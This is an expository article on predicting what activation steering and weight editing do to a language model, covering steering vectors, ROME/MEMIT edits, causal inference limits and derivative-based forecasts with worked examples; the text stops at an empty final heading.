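# Predicting what activation steering and weight editing will do to a language model, and testing the predictions

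## Steering, weight editing and what counts as a prediction

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Activation steering and weight editing change the model's behaviour without a new prompt or general retraining. Steering adds a vector to the numbers the model computes while it runs, and the effect ends when the vector is no longer added. Weight editing changes some of the model's stored parameters, so its effect lasts. Both can fail to produce the intended change, and both can change other behaviours unintentionally. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight models toward behaviours from a list of 67, one at a time. On average, steering toward one behaviour shifted roughly 22 to 33 of the others. Measuring these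 effects took about 128,000 generated texts per model. Predicting them could avoid much of that work and help people catch a bad intervention before deploying it.

### Inside the model

Most language models are transformers: stacks of layers, often a few dozen, through which a vector for each token passes in turn. Each layer has two working parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the multilayer perceptron (MLP, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each token position separately. Both add their output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it:

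h(layer l) = h(layer l − 1) + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the activation into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Every layer reads from the same sum and adds to it, so a vector added at layer 10 is part of the input to every later layer.

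Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), among other tools, to find out what an activation contains. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that reads a property of the text from activations; Ong and colleagues fit one for each of their 67 behaviours. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active parts. Each part has its own direction, called an SAE feature, and many features correspond to a recognisable topic or style. But a probe can read information that doesn't affect the model's output, and neither tool establishes what an activation does.

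Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, such as one asking for the city of the Space Needle. They ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, then a third time with the same noise but one activation restored to its clean value. Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs mattered much more than attention at that token, and the researchers used this finding to decide where to edit.

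### Steering

The steering rule is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced roughly this form of the method, calling it Activation Addition. Earlier work had searched for each vector by gradient descent, whereas Activation Addition needs only two runs of the model, for example on the prompts "Love" and "Hate". The difference between the two sets of activations is multiplied by a coefficient and added to the residual stream when the model processes another prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with abuse and the steered model with a declaration of love. With a wedding vector injected at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2 XL's completions contained wedding words, compared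 with about 2% without it.

A single pair of prompts differs in many accidental ways besides the intended one. Contrastive Activation Addition, as *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes it, therefore averages over many pairs. The usual construction today is the difference of means, which Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, apply to 50 texts that show a concept and 50 that lack it:

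v = (mean activation on the positive examples) − (mean activation on the negative examples)

Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of several thousand. Two cheerful texts give the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2). Two gloomy texts give (1, 2) and (3, 4), with mean (2, 3). The steering vector is then v = (3, −1). A new prompt with activation (2, 2) moves to (3.5, 1.5) at α = 0.5 and to (8, 0) at α = 2.

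Now suppose the second coordinate tracks how formal the text is. The cheerful examples happened to be less formal than the gloomy ones, so steering toward cheer has the side effect of lowering formality by exactly α. At α = 2, there is also a problem with the first coordinate. No example had a value near 8, so the later layers receive an input unlike the ones that produced sensible text. Across 1.4 million steered generations, Fan and colleagues found that as α rises, fewer answers fail because the push is too weak and more are incoherent, with the success rate peaking at an intermediate α. The arithmetic is also exact only at the layer where the vector is added. The later layers are not linear, so doubling α need not double the change in the text.

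The strength α is hard to interpret without knowing how v was computed and scaled. Ong and colleagues scale v to unit length and multiply it by a factor that evens out magnitudes across layers, while many others use the raw difference. Fan and colleagues also steered along the weights of a trained probe, which on two of their three models needed an α about 20 times larger than steering along the difference of means.

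The examples used to compute v also matter, though studies disagree about how much. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) held the steering procedure fixed and varied only the activations used to build the vector. Activations from the last token of a prompt asking for the behaviour, before any answer was generated, gave an average success rate of 0.476, compared with 0.198 for activations averaged over the tokens of answers that display the behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven prompt formats and found no clear winner, although the resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions. That study used one model and multiple-choice questions, while Ye and colleagues scored free text from three models, which may explain the difference. Because the same target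 behaviour can produce different vectors, a prediction has to specify the vector, layer and strength, not only a target such as "emoji".

Patching a layer may not predict what steering at that layer will do, even though both change its activation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares the two in two settings. Replacing the activation at one layer with one from a run that produced the desired answer had less than 2% of the effect of patching all the remaining layers. Steering at the same layer had 54% and 82% of that effect, but only with vectors 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change. A steered model can reach the right answer from an activation that no ordinary prompt would produce.

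### Weight editing

The best-known weight edits treat part of the MLP as a store of facts. An MLP has two matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming activation into a longer vector k, the key. The second, W, turns the key into a value, m = Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed this reading at the level of single neurons. Each entry of k measures how well the input fits some pattern, and a corresponding vector holds what the layer writes when the input fits. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the layer's output as the sum of these vectors, each weighted by its entry of k. Meng, Bau and colleagues instead treat W as a whole. Given keys K and values V, any W that approximately satisfies WK = V works as a lookup table,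 whatever the individual neurons represent.

Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, changes one such matrix in one middle layer. To move the Space Needle to Paris it goes through three steps:

1. It computes a key for the subject, by averaging k over some 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle".
2. It searches by gradient descent for a value that makes "Paris" the likely answer when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the completions of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the subject remains a tower.
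3. It changes W so that the new key returns the new value, with as little disturbance as possible to the pairs already in the store.

A formula gives the third step directly, without training. The change is rank-one, meaning it is a single column times a single row. Other keys that overlap with that row also get part of the new value, and this is one way a ripple effect can start.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which does this for thousands of facts over a range of layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the activation in the last of these layers that would produce the new answer. It then edits the layers in order, starting from the lowest, and each layer's matrix makes a roughly equal part of the required change. It recomputes the activations after each layer because an edit in layer 3 alters the keys in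 layer 4. Nobody has a list of the associations already in the matrix, so MEMIT represents them by statistics of keys from ordinary text, and a number λ sets how much weight these get relative to the new facts. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of their paraphrases. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT to represent methods that first locate a fact and then edit it.

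### Removing a direction: in the run or in the weights

Steering and weight editing are less separate than their names suggest, and for one intervention they coincide exactly. Directional ablation takes a direction d, a vector of length 1, and removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

h′ = h − d(dᵀh)

The number dᵀh is the size of that part. Every contribution to the residual stream has the form Wz, where W is a matrix that writes to the stream and z is the input to that matrix. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives the step that moves the operation from the run to the weights:

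Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

On the left, the model computes its usual contribution, and a separate step then removes the component along d. On the right, an edited matrix W′ = W − ddᵀW produces the same result directly. The two sides are equal for every z, so editing the weights once has the same effect as removing the component at every token.

For example, take d = (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The input z = (1, 1) gives Wz = (3, 3). The component of Wz along d is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2, and subtracting 4.2d from Wz leaves (0.48, −0.36). The edited matrix W′ has rows (0.8, −0.32) and (−0.6, 0.24), and W′z is also (0.48, −0.36).

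The residual stream is a sum of such contributions, so if none of them has a part along d, neither does the sum. This holds only if the edit covers every matrix that writes to the stream, which *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists as the embedding matrices, the attention output matrices and the MLP output matrices. Any constant term that a layer adds needs the same projection. The run-time version likewise has to cover every layer, since later layers can write the component back in. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes its direction from layer 40 of an 80-layer model but projects it out at all 80.

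The results of removing a direction do not always match the algebra. *The Pain Axis* (2026) removed a direction both by editing weights and by intervening at run time, then measured how much of it remained. The weight edit removed it completely at every layer, but the run-time versions left part of it. Some of those versions acted on only one layer or a band of layers, so a remainder was expected, and the paper acknowledges that its implementation may have had faults. Measuring the remainder takes little compute, and a null result from an ablation is hard to interpret without it.

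The same projection can also be scaled. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) adds αddᵀW to the weights W, where d is a direction for a writing style, to strengthen that style, or subtracts it to weaken the style. Strengthening multiplies the activation's existing component along d, so it cannot create one where there is none.

Ordinary steering adds αv regardless of h, so no change to W can reproduce it, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* points out. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes steering as a change of parameters. The two are compatible because a layer that computes Wh + b has a constant term b, the bias, and adding αv to b has the same effect as steering at every token. Turner and colleagues had already called their vectors "virtual bias terms". Knowing whether a change is made during the run or in the weights therefore tells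 a forecaster little, and where the two versions are exactly equivalent, the same prediction applies to both.

### Three questions about a prediction

Papers that claim to predict the outcome of an intervention often differ widely in what they predict, when they predict it, and what form the prediction takes.

A prediction may concern the intended effect, a side effect, or the breakdown of the text into repetition or nonsense. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues test their edits for roughly these three outcomes. After an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player, the model should answer "baseball" to the original question and to paraphrases of it (the intended effect), should still say that Kobe Bryant played basketball (no side effect), and should not produce "baseball baseball baseball" (no breakdown). For steering on multiple-choice questions, Braun and colleagues measure the intended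 effect as a change in logit difference, which is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the answer that does not. For free text, most groups have a second language model score the output.

How useful a prediction is depends on when it can be made. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) uses only the unmodified model. He applies its output matrix to activations from intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, and counts how often the correct answer already ranks first. Steering tends to work where this happens often. Ong and colleagues' main method also uses only unsteered text. It estimates what a steering vector will look like a few layers later and reads the result with probes. Both methods make forecasts in the strict sense, because they predict the result before anyone runs the intervention. Fan and colleagues let the steered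 model write up to six tokens and predict the rest from the activations so far. This is too late to be a forecast, but early enough to avoid most of the computation in a search for the right α. Other predictions rely on records of similar interventions. One of the comparison methods in Ong and colleagues' study predicts that a new steering vector will have the same side effects as the most similar vector already measured.

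| Predictor | What it predicts | When | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-lens accuracy (Billa) | Intended effect | Before any intervention | Ranking of concepts and of layers |
| Propagation and probes (Ong and colleagues) | Side effects | Before any intervention | Ranking and sign |
| Nearest measured vector (Ong and colleagues) | Side effects | After similar interventions | Copied effects, scored as a ranking |
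| Early-token classifier (Fan and colleagues) | Intended effect and breakdown | After a few steered tokens | Probability of too weak, successful or too strong |

What each method predicts, listed in the last column, determines how a developer can use it. A developer can use a predicted sign to see whether refusals will go up or down, and a ranking to decide which behaviours to check first. Judging whether a change stays within some tolerance requires a predicted size, and none of these four predictors gives a calibrated one, which Ong and colleagues state as a limitation of their method. A method can also do well at one kind of prediction and badly at another. Theirs predicts the sign of side effects better than simple baselines do, but a plain list of which behaviours are generally easy to disturb is better at finding the largest side effects.

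### Spearman rank correlation

Rankings are the commonest form, and the usual score for them is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It compares two orderings of the same items. A value of 1 means identical order, −1 exactly reversed order, and 0 no overall tendency either way. Without ties, and with g for the gap between an item's two ranks and n for the number of items, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of g²) / (n(n² − 1))

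Suppose someone forecasts how a steering vector will affect five other behaviours and then measures the changes:

| Measured behaviour | Forecast score | Rank | Measured change | Rank | g² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of explanation | 0.9 | 1 | +0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Humour | 0.6 | 2 | −0.40 | 5 | 9 |
| Warmth | 0.3 | 3 | +0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| Hedging | 0.1 | 4 | +0.10 | 3 | 1 |
| Formality | −0.2 | 5 | −0.10 | 4 | 1 |

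The squared gaps add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. Most of that total comes from humour, whose rank was badly mispredicted. With only five items, this score is weak evidence, since about a quarter of random orderings would score at least as high.

Ong and colleagues give two reasons for using ranks. Their judge model's scores have an order but no fixed unit, and the order of side effects is more consistent across repeated measurements than their size. However, ρ measures only order. If we subtract 1 from each measured change in the table, ρ is still 0.4, but four of the five forecast signs are then wrong.

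The correlation also depends on which items are ranked. Billa reports ρ between 0.86 and 0.91 for a ranking of 24 families of concepts by how far steering can raise the probability of a single next token. Ong and colleagues report ρ between 0.27 and 0.39. They mostly rank the many behaviours that one vector might disturb, as judged from whole texts, and average the result over vectors. Because the rankings differ in these ways, the figures alone do not show that intended effects are easier to predict than side effects.

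## Why past records do not settle what an intervention will do

A developer who has just built a steering vector v has no data on its effects, because nobody has yet run the model with it. They may have millions of ordinary transcripts and can record the activations behind each one, but these all come from the unaltered model. They need the distribution of answers when the activation h at some layer becomes h + αv, but have it only for unmodified h. The same problem arises with a new weight edit, since every log comes from the old weights.

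### Observing and intervening

Statisticians call data observational if it comes from an undisturbed system, and interventional if someone has deliberately changed the system. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three rungs. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) puts these rungs into mathematical form. The lowest rung, association, covers how seeing X changes what we should expect of Y. The middle rung, intervention, covers what happens to Y if we set X ourselves, and forecasts of steering belong on this rung. The top rung, the counterfactual, covers what would have happened in one particular case, given what did happen.

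Answers on the first two rungs can be opposite, as one of their examples shows. In an imaginary population, a quarter of the people are naturally resistant to a disease. Only resistant people develop a certain symptom, and doctors give a drug mostly to people with that symptom. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one. The records are accurate, but they show higher survival among treated patients because most of those patients were already resistant.

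Bareinboim and colleagues describe such systems with structural causal models, which consist of variables, a function that computes each variable from others and from background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. Intervening on X, written do(X = x), means replacing the function that computes X with the constant x and leaving the other functions unchanged. A language model fits this description unusually well, with the prompt and the random draws used in sampling as the background factors and each layer as a function. Steering adds αv to the output of the function that computes h, which is a milder change than fixing h at a constant, but the framework allows both.

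*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the three rungs to refusal. Suppose a probe at some layer accurately predicts whether the model will refuse a request. This shows that refusal is readable at that layer, but not that changing the activation there will change refusals. An earlier layer may represent something else that affects both the activation and refusals, much as natural resistance affected both treatment and survival. The paper also sorts 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and finds that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use only out of habit.

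### The causal hierarchy theorem

More transcripts would not settle every question about what an intervention will do. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model, even complete knowledge of a lower rung leaves some question on a higher rung unanswered. Here "almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception.

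Observational data never determine the effects of every intervention, because for every causal model there is another with exactly the same observational distribution and a different response to some intervention. If the variables in the original model depend on one another, the second model can have a single hidden factor that drives all of them. It reproduces every correlation, but setting one variable does nothing to the rest. If the variables in the original are independent, the second model can add a dependence that cancels out in the observational data. In one of the paper's examples, treatment and recovery look like two separate fair coin flips. This pattern fits a mechanism in which the treatment does nothing, but it also fits one in which treating everybody raises the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4. So even if two behaviours are uncorrelated in ordinary transcripts, steering one may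 still change the other.

The proof covers models with finitely many possible values and no causal loops. These restrictions matter little here, because computers store activations at finite precision and each token depends only on earlier ones. The theorem also applies only to people who have nothing but the data, which is a much more important limit. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that data combined with some knowledge of the causal structure can often answer a causal question, so the theorem does not make causal inference impossible in general. A language model's weights are its mechanisms, and someone who knows the mechanisms completely can simulate the intervention.

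There is also no gap when only the prompt changes. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) shows that the three rungs coincide for a language model when one conditions only on the prompt, which is the root variable because nothing else in the model causes it. Logs of past prompts and answers are therefore good evidence of what the same model will do with a similar new prompt. Steering and weight editing act inside the model, where every activation has causes that may also affect the answer by another route.

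### Three networks with the same record

A very small case shows what goes wrong. Take three networks with two activations each, h1 and h2, and suppose that on every natural input the two are equal. Network A outputs h1, network B outputs h2, and network C outputs 2h1 − h2. On an input where both activations are 3, all three networks output 3, and they agree in the same way on every other natural input. Now add 1 to h1:

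| Network | Output rule | Before | After adding 1 to h1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | h1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B | h2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2h1 − h2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) treats models like these, which share their entire history but differ under intervention, as a finite, deterministic case of the theorem. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

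Suppose a forecaster fits a ridge regression to natural data from one of the networks. Ridge regression is ordinary linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights, so it minimises

sum of (y − w1h1 − w2h2)² + λ(w1² + w2²)

Because h1 and h2 always have the same value, which we can call t, and the output y is also t, the data constrain only the sum w1 + w2. The penalty then favours the most even split:

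w1 = w2 = S / (2S + λ), where S is the sum of t² over the data

With S = 100 and λ = 1, both weights are about 0.498, so the forecast for adding 1 to h1 is about 0.5 for all three networks, which is wrong for each. More natural data would only bring the weights closer to 0.5. A more sophisticated method would not help, because the three datasets are identical and any method would give the same forecast for all three networks.

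The regression does predict the effect of one intervention almost exactly. Adding 1 to both activations raises the output of every network by 1, and the forecast is a rise of 0.995. For a steering vector that adds a to h1 and b to h2, the error is proportional to a − b, apart from the small effect of the penalty, so the forecast fails only along the direction in which the natural data never vary.

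Exact equality is an extreme assumption. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with two activations that always cancel, and describes this as unlikely in practical models, though possible when the inputs vary in few directions. But near-equality causes much the same problem. Suppose h1 and h2 in network A differ slightly, their variation along the direction (1, −1) is uncorrelated with the variation they share, and the total squared variation along that direction is a tenth of λ. The regression then recovers only one eleventh of the difference between the two weights, and forecasts a change of about 0.55 when the true change is 1.

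Ong and colleagues use a ridge regression on unsteered activations to estimate how a steering vector will look a few layers later, so their map has the same ambiguity in directions where activations on ordinary text vary little. Their forecasts of sign still beat simple baselines, so ordinary text must contain some of the information needed to predict steering effects. How much it contains depends on the steering vector, particularly on whether the vector points in a direction along which natural activations already vary.

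### Activations outside the natural range

Common interventions often push activations into regions where natural ones do not occur. Grant and colleagues checked three: adding a difference of means, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and swapping in part of an activation along directions found by a trained search. They tested the first two on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each method, they measured the earth mover's distance between altered and natural activations, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. All three distances were larger than the baseline distance between natural activations and other natural activations. The very long vectors in the study by Shih and colleagues are a more drastic case.

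Even patching, which uses only natural values, can combine them in ways that no input produces. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape for which this cannot happen is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

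The worst consequence for a forecaster is that an intervention may activate a part of the network that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues give a small example with three internal units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. One of them outputs zero on every natural input. Adding the difference of means to one of the class B inputs changes the network's decision to A, as intended, but the whole effect passes through that unit. When they move the altered activation back into the range natural for class A, the effect disappears. Because the unit outputs zero on all natural data, we cannot infer its outgoing weight from that data. Changing the weight from 1 to −1 would leave every natural output the same but move the steered score from +0.5 to −0.5.

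The same altered activation can also leave the output unchanged in one context and change it in another. In an extension of the example, the steered network stays with A until a context variable exceeds 0.75, then switches to a third class, C. The unsteered network never switches to C while the variable is below 1. A test with the variable at 0.5 would show nothing unusual.

Leaving the natural range is not always harmful. If the next layer's weights map the direction of the departure to zero, that layer's output does not change. Distance from the natural range is still a useful warning sign. In a synthetic classification task, Grant and colleagues found that it accounted for 73% of the variance in how well a learned intervention carried over to classes outside its training set. There is little reason to expect a figure from such a small task to hold for a language model, and they acknowledge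 having no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

### Can the missing data simply be generated?

One objection to this argument is that the interventional data are missing only because nobody has generated them yet. Unlike a doctor, who can't both treat and not treat the same patient, anyone with a model's weights can run the same prompt with and without a steering vector as often as they like.

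The objection is largely right when a developer is considering only one vector, at one layer of one model. Ong and colleagues tested each steering vector on 96 prompts at five strengths, with four samples per prompt at each strength, for a total of 1,920 texts. Most developers can run a test of that size, and they should do so before relying on any forecast.

The amount of testing grows quickly with the number of choices. A developer who wants to steer two behaviours at once has 2,211 pairs to choose from in a list of 67. Testing every pair with 1,920 texts each, with both strengths rising together, takes about 4.2 million texts. Varying the two strengths independently takes 21 million, and also trying ten layers takes over 200 million. Someone then has to score the texts for every behaviour of interest. Joshi and colleagues count the human labelling of outputs among the main reasons why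 interventional evidence is expensive. Much of the work also has to be repeated when a new model comes out, because the old steering vectors are specific to the old model's activations.

Running the intervention also shows only what happens on the tested prompts. A test of 1,920 texts has about a 98% chance of missing an effect that appears in one conversation in 100,000, yet a service with a million conversations a day would produce that effect about ten times daily. Other effects may need a context that short test prompts don't contain, such as the later stages of a long task, when earlier steered answers have become part of the input. Grant and colleagues point out that ruling out such context-dependent changes would require testing every possible context, which is infeasible. More computing power lets researchers test more combinations, but it helps much less with contexts that nobody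 thought to include.

The lack of a record is a practical problem for anyone who has the weights. A forecast is most useful when there are many candidate interventions to compare, or when the important effects are slow or rare. A forecast that reduces a thousand candidates to ten, or identifies the behaviours to examine most closely, is useful even if someone then tests all ten.

### Substitutes for a record

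Every forecast made without a record relies on another source of information, and using that source requires an assumption. Researchers seldom state these assumptions. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The ten were chosen deliberately, so the result is weak evidence of how common the omission is. A second check of 30 papers also found no such section, but it used only titles, abstracts and basic publication details.

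The weights contain everything about the network that determines the outcome, so a prediction that uses them in full requires assumptions only about the prompts. But using them in full means running the intervention. A method that uses less computation has to simplify, for instance by multiplying the derivative of the output with respect to the activation by the size of the change. This assumes that the network's response stays proportional to the change even when the change is large. The silent unit violates this assumption because its derivative is zero while its input is below zero, so the derivative can't be used to predict what happens once the change switches the unit on.

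Ong and colleagues fit their forecaster on between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered texts per model, a small fraction of what the full measurement took. This approach works only if relations between natural activations still hold when someone adds the steering vector, and the three networks show how that can fail. If the forecaster describes activations by SAE features, it also depends on those features being the units the network actually uses. As evidence against this, Lin and Liu cite a finding that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

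Trial interventions provide real outcomes, but for interventions other than the one being predicted. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, switched off random sets of components in image classifiers, 50,000 to 200,000 times depending on the model, and used the results to predict the effect of switching off new sets. A forecast from trials assumes that the new intervention resembles them in relevant ways. Shah and colleagues point out that setting weights to zero systematically shifts activations off their natural distribution, so it doesn't cleanly remove a component. Their predictor learns the effect of that particular shift, and a steering vector may cause a different one.

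Results from other models are the easiest substitute to obtain, because someone else has already run the experiments. They help only if the two models produce the behaviour in similar ways. Agreement in ordinary use is weak evidence of that, since networks A, B and C agree perfectly but produce the behaviour differently. Ong and colleagues found that a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers dominated the side effects in all three of their models, which suggests that some results transfer. However, the place of safety-related behaviours in the pattern of side effects differed substantially between the two model families. Developers therefore have the least reason to rely on measurements from another family when predicting whether a new vector will weaken refusals.

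## Predicting from derivatives, and where the linear approximation fails

The cheapest forecast from a model's weights multiplies a derivative by the size of the change, and so treats the network's response as proportional.

### The first-order forecast

Let M be an output measure, a single number such as the logit difference between two answers. For a fixed prompt, M depends on the activation h at one layer and token position. The gradient ∇M lists how fast M changes with each coordinate of h. For a shift δ in the activation, Taylor's theorem gives

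M(h + δ) − M(h) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the dot product of the gradient and δ. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as h moves. In a smooth network, halving a small δ halves the first term, quarters the second and cuts the remainder to about an eighth. The first-order forecast uses only the first term.

In steering, δ is αv, so the forecast is α(∇M · v). If a measure of cheerfulness has the gradient (0.2, 0.1), the forecast for the earlier cheer vector, v = (3, −1), at α = 2 is 2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1. If a measure of formality has the gradient (0, 0.4), its forecast is −0.8. The same formula therefore covers both the intended effect and the side effects. But the forecast is linear in α, so it can't reproduce a success rate that peaks at an intermediate strength. For a weight edit, derivatives with respect to the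 weights replace ∇M, and comparing the gradients of two facts gives a first guess at whether editing one will disturb the other.

M has to be differentiable, but a judge model's score for sampled text is not, because sampling picks discrete tokens. A forecaster therefore needs a differentiable stand-in, such as the log-probability of a typical refusal. Any mismatch between the stand-in and the behaviour adds further error to the prediction.

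### A worked example

The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a number x into a probability. It is steepest at x = 0 and almost flat far from it. Its slope is σ(1 − σ), and its second derivative is σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ). Suppose an intervention raises x by 4:

| Starting input | True change in probability | First-order forecast | Second-order forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 1.06 |
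| 1 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.06 |

At −2 the slope is 0.105, so the forecast is 0.42, which is too low because the curve gets steeper on the way. At 1 the slope is 0.197, so the forecast is 0.79, which is too high because the curve flattens out. The forecasts also rank the two cases in the wrong order.

Adding the second-order term, ½ × second derivative × 4², contributes 0.64 in the first case and −0.73 in the second. The errors shrink from 0.34 to 0.30 and from 0.52 to 0.20, and the forecasts now rank the two effects correctly. Both forecasts are still poor because the curvature, like the slope, changes along the step. The first would raise the probability from 0.12 to 1.18, which is impossible.

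If M were x itself instead of the probability, the first-order forecast would be 4 in both cases, which is correct. Some of the error in a derivative forecast therefore depends on the choice of output measure.

### Attribution patching

Measuring the exact effect of activation patching requires a separate run of the model for each component, such as an attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention layer) or an MLP neuron. Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which instead estimates each effect using the first-order forecast with δ = a′ − a, where a is the original activation and a′ is its replacement.

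One backward pass covers every component because of how backpropagation works. It starts from M at the output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time. If a layer adds f(h) to the residual stream, the gradient g just after the layer gives the gradient just before it:

gradient before the layer = g + Jᵀg

J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The first part is the effect that bypasses the layer, and the second is the effect that passes through it. Calculating the gradient at the first layer also produces the gradient at every later activation. Two forward passes give all the shifts δ, and the rest is dot products. This can avoid a great deal of computation. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

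Derivatives save compute in the same way for steering. For each prompt, one backward pass and a thousand dot products are enough to forecast the effects of a thousand candidate vectors on M. But each new output measure needs its own backward pass, so forecasting side effects on 67 behaviours takes 67 backward passes per prompt. With only one vector and one measure, the derivative saves nothing, because running the steered model once takes less compute than a backward pass.

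In an early check of the approximation, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*) compared approximate and exact effects for the connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The approximate effects explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). For one connection whose effect was greatly overestimated, they moved the activation gradually from its original value to its patched value. The output measure rose quickly and then levelled off, like the logistic function for inputs above 1, so the estimate based on the initial slope was too large.

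Syed and colleagues also report a best-fit slope of 0.531, but this doesn't support their conclusion that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the two sets of scores had almost the same standard deviation, and the slope is low because they agree weakly. Even so, on two of three tasks, ranking connections by their attribution patching scores was better than a method based on exact patching at recovering the circuits that researchers had earlier worked out by hand.

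They also point out that if M is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and the original output, the first-order forecast is "no effect" for every intervention. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it seems a natural way to measure total side effects. But it is zero without an intervention and can't be negative, so the starting point is a minimum and the gradient there is zero.

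### Important components with small forecasts

Kramár and colleagues looked for components whose effects were forecast to be small but were actually large when measured exactly. These underestimates are the dangerous errors when researchers use forecasts to choose what to test, because nobody will test a component that appears not to matter, whereas an overestimate wastes only one run. The team found two common causes of underestimates in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

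The linear approximation can fail when attention is saturated. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token it can read, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is a logistic function of its score. Suppose that score, measured relative to the other tokens, falls from 5 to −3. The weight falls from 0.99 to 0.05, but the slope at 5 is so small that the linear approximation predicts a drop of only 0.05. The remedy is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and apply the linear approximation only after the softmax. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

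The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 10 to the output directly and removes 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the forecast is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is ten times too small. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the forecasts. When they block the layer responsible for the −9.9, the forecast rises to 10 and the component stands out. Because the average has no sign, it can be used to find components worth testing but not to predict whether the behaviour will go up or down.

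They also provide a diagnostic for effects that the forecasts missed. It sets aside the components with the largest forecasts and patches random subsets of the others. To estimate each component's own effect, it subtracts the average effect of the subsets that don't include the component from the average effect of those that do. A statistical test then uses the spread of the measurements to set an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect still missed. The method assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up.

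### Measuring the curvature

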